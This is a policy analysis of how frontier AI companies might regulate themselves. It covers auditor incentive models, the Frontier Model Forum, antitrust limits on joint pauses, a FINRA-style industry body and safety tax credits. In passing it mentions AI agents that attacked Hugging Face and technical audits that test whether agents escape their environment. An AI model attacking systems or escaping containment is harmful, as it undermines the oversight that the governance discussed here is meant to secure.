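Customers tell AI brands apart, and Anthropic presents itself as the careful one. A company that does this may gain business when a rival has an accident. So AI companies have less reason to worry about each other's safety than nuclear operators had after Three Mile Island.

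### What outsiders can see

Anyone can try a released model and read its system card. Training and internal use are much harder to observe, and even Hugging Face couldn't tell at first whose agents had attacked it.

AI companies don't see much more of their rivals' models than the public does. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation in 2025, but it covered only models that the public could already use. An article in Lawfare suggests that the companies may have feared attracting regulators' attention if they worked together on unreleased models.

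Auditors could fill the gap, depending on what they examine. *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024) takes three categories of audit from a British government review. Governance audits check that a company follows its procedures, empirical audits measure a system's effects on people, and technical audits look for ways the system can fail. A governance audit might confirm that OpenAI has a written plan for keeping agents off the internet. A technical audit would put agents in the test environment and check whether they got out. Existing rules mostly call for governance audits, which are cheaper but give no direct evidence about the system.

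The White House Accord sets no single standard for its outside audits. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. He suggested starting from the work of established standards organisations (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

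Even METR at Anthropic and Apollo Research at OpenAI depend on companies that chose them and could decline to renew the arrangements. A thorough auditor that finds a serious flaw might lose its contract to a more lenient one. Keith reports that Utah legislators are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors.

### How to pay an auditor

Bova adds auditors to the kind of race that Han and colleagues studied, in which developers go faster if they skip precautions. Careful auditing costs more than careless auditing, and each auditor decides whether to invest in good tools. In the main example, a good auditor has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company and then slows it to half the speed of a careful one, while a bad auditor catches nobody. Investing in good tools leaves an auditor 1 unit worse off, so auditors need some other reason to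 do it. Companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide how careful to be.

Suppose the government pays auditors a bounty of 1.2 for every unsafe company they catch. Companies take precautions when they know an auditor is good, so the auditor catches nobody, earns no bounty and is still 1 unit worse off for having invested in good tools. Auditors therefore stop investing in them, and companies go back to skipping precautions. A larger bounty would not solve this, because a good auditor would still have nobody to catch.

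The government could pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back if it later discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company. A good auditor's clients would take care, so the auditor would keep the payment and end up 0.2 ahead. A bad auditor would lose the payment and end up with nothing, because its clients would skip precautions. In simulations with 50 auditors and 50 companies, this payment scheme led many auditors to invest in good tools when the risk was moderate, although some still became complacent.

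The same auditors can slow down work that was already safe enough. In the model, skipping precautions is worthwhile when risk is low, so an auditor who punishes it does more harm than good. This happens more often if the government pays too much or auditors catch too high a proportion of unsafe companies. A government inspector as skilled as the good auditors would stop all unsafe conduct at moderate risk, but would also slow more low-risk work, because an inspector has no financial reason to stop looking.

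Bova gives an example in which language models have a disaster risk of around 50% and developers go about four times as fast without precautions. Auditing would then mostly slow worthwhile work. This is a strange conclusion when the risk is so high, and it depends on the basic model's assumption that a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. Bova also considers a version in which outsiders suffer. If their losses equal, for example, 20% of what society gains from having the technology early, auditing does much more good, and slowing companies down is less of a concern.

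In the model, the law makes audits compulsory, and the government pays for good work and watches for accidents the auditors should have prevented. Under the accord, by contrast, companies hire their own auditors, and no rule makes an auditor return its fee if it misses something. Bova expects companies in an open market would pay more for auditors they thought would judge them favourably.

### What the Frontier Model Forum can do to its members

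To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks, and its safety reviews must be able to delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside evaluations and help fund the Forum for at least three years. The Forum's *Membership* page lists these requirements but mentions no fine or expulsion for a member that stops meeting them.

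The Forum could expel a member only if its internal rules allowed it. Expulsion might not hurt a company much, since xAI sells its models without being a member. The Forum might also never expel anyone, just as the association behind Responsible Care never did.

The Frontier Model Forum does more to protect its members from outsiders than to check on the members. Its *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 they had used their voluntary agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also planned to try sharing information with non-member frontier companies. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation.

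This sharing is useful and directly benefits the companies. But a member could report every jailbreak it found while cutting its own tests from two months to two weeks, and the others would have no way to punish it under the agreement.

### When rivals agree to wait

Before rival AI companies can punish each other for rushing, they have to agree on how long each should wait. American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky.

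Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. But courts automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, whatever the companies' motives. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a joint pause could fall into this category, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

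The danger depends on how the companies arrange the pause:

- If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. However, one company's failed test would still hold up another company's product.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement to pause, the risk is greatest. Promises to notify each other, verify compliance and punish cheating would make the pause more credible, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement exists.

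Safety may not be a sufficient defence in an antitrust case. An association of engineers once argued that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. Even so, a company could spend years in court and have to pay triple damages if it lost.

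The government has given companies little official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. On 23 February 2026, they asked for comments on a replacement, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). In mid-November, the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether guidance on AI safety was needed. Most opposed an exemption from antitrust law, though many wanted guidance.

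*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei asked in September for an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that leading companies might use safety to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work but offered to meet any company with a concern.

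Suspicion of safety agreements between companies is reasonable, because companies can use them to do less about safety. The European Union, for example, fined carmakers that had agreed to limit their emissions technology (Loupia, 2026, *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*).

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would protect companies that share information or delay a model in good faith and only to reduce listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. Companies would have to tell the Justice Department before a joint delay and, if sued, prove their motives. The department could still ask a court to stop them.

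A Just Security article, whose writers gave the bill's sponsors input, calls antitrust fears a central reason why companies don't cooperate more. Meserole's testimony supports this. He said the Forum's members had talked cautiously about how to identify distillation but had not discussed how to counter it, even though stopping it would help them all. But antitrust law can't explain why companies don't do more on their own, since it doesn't stop OpenAI, for example, from delaying a model or hiring a stricter auditor.

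### How the industry measures up

Regulation became a more credible prospect after the November elections, although Trump could veto a bill. Among the conditions for self-regulation, a credible prospect of regulation is the one the industry now meets best, and also the one that could change fastest.

| Condition | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few members | Partly met | A handful of American companies lead, but foreign rivals are only months behind |
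| Shared reputation | Partly met | Legislators respond to the whole industry, while customers distinguish between brands |
| Others can observe members | Mostly unmet, but improving | METR and Apollo have close access at two companies, but companies choose their auditors and share no audit standard |
| Penalties for breaking the rules | Unmet | The accord has no penalties, and the Forum advertises none |
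| Government might plausibly regulate | Met for now | Democrats won Congress and have a bill with audits and an emergency stop |

### A regulator that the industry runs and the government supervises

A body like the one that oversees stockbrokers could supply the missing penalties. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposes an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Every American brokerage firm must belong to FINRA, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and requires most of its directors to be independent of the industry.

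FINRA writes detailed rules for brokers. Minor changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months.

If a brokerage firm lies to retired customers about risky bonds, FINRA can examine the firm's records, fine it, make it repay the customers, suspend it or permanently bar it from the business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

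Under Thomas's proposal, Congress would create a supervising agency and require AI developers above a certain size to join a self-regulatory body built from the Frontier Model Forum. If a model scored above a threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before release. If the developer released the model anyway, the body could fine it and suspend the model. The agency could go to court if the body did nothing. Because every large developer would have to follow the same rules, a careful one would not fall behind its American rivals. The law would also let members agree on standards without breaking antitrust rules.

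The members of such a body might run it in their own interests, since there would be perhaps a dozen of them, all powerful, and Thomas would give each a seat on the board. To limit this risk, he would add independent directors and strong protection for whistleblowers. He also argues that a dozen companies are easier to watch than FINRA's more than 3,000 firms, among which Bernie Madoff hid his fraud.

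However, the most severe penalty, barring a company, is a less believable threat when an industry has few companies. If FINRA bars one broker, customers can choose from thousands of others. Barring OpenAI would disrupt many businesses at once, so an industry body would hesitate to do it. Bova finds it implausible that a regulator could shut a powerful AI company out of a market where it is well established, and suggests slowing the company down instead.

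The proposal would also do little about a Chinese developer that posts its model online for anyone to download, and it would need Congress to pass a bill. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark Thomas argues that a deal is possible because the industry would get uniform national rules and safety advocates would get enforceable ones, but disagreement over state laws has already held up other bills. Thomas also acknowledges that many of the proposal's details are still unspecified. The basic idea isn't new. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) pointed to FINRA and to the similar body that sets reliability rules for the electricity grid.

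### Paying companies to be careful

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, assumes that mandates are politically infeasible and proposes rewards instead. Companies would get tax credits for safety research, and customers would get them for buying AI that meets a safety standard. Government buyers would favour developers with good safety records. A company that invented a safety technique would have to license it to rivals at a modest price, so that it earned something while others could use the technique. The president would also award a medal for safety research.

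A tax credit can make up for a low returned share. In the earlier example, where a safety measure cost $5 million but was worth only $2 million to the company, a credit covering more than 60% of the cost would make the measure profitable. Arbel models the credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. The companies already had money, but the credit changed how they spent it. Similarly, OpenAI already had computing power it could have used for safety. It promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but, Arbel says, gave the team only 1% to 2%.

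The hardest problem is deciding what counts as safety research, because a project that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. A company could claim the credit for work it was going to do anyway, and the public would get no additional research for its money. Arbel doubts that rich companies would devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy, and he and a co-author have designed audits to prevent it, but claiming the credit for work already planned wouldn't take an elaborate scheme.

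Evidence that prestige works has a similar weakness. Arbel cites a federal programme that recognises workplaces with good safety practices. Injury rates at these workplaces are about half the industry average, but safe workplaces are presumably more likely to apply, so the programme may have caused only part of the difference.

Rewards also work better for some safety measures than for others. A credit can pay for researchers and computers, but it would have to be enormous to make up for losing the lead in a close race. Government purchasing can even discourage safety measures, as Anthropic's lost Pentagon contract showed.

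### What could happen without a new law

Arbel offers rewards as a way around political opposition to mandates, but Congress would still have to approve tax credits and compulsory licensing. The administration could probably create a medal and give some preference to careful suppliers without Congress.

The antitrust agencies could also act alone. In 2014 they announced that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law, and Just Security recommends a similar statement on AI. A statement would not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing, which is partly why Congress passed a law in 2015 to protect the sharing of cyberattack information. Mondaq says the 2014 statement is a good model for sharing vulnerabilities but doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the timing of releases. Companies with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a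 business review letter, though the answer often takes months.

Companies could improve their audits now. Each could commission a technical audit of its training and internal use, let the auditor publish the results, and agree to a long contract that it can't cancel over bad findings. It could also borrow from Bova's model by paying a fixed fee that the auditor must return after missing a serious problem it should have found. The Forum could make such audits a condition of membership, after checking with antitrust lawyers that the rule didn't unfairly exclude smaller rivals.

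None of these steps would force a reluctant company to take part. Only an act of Congress could make membership compulsory, give fines the force of law, or provide firm legal protection for a joint delay.
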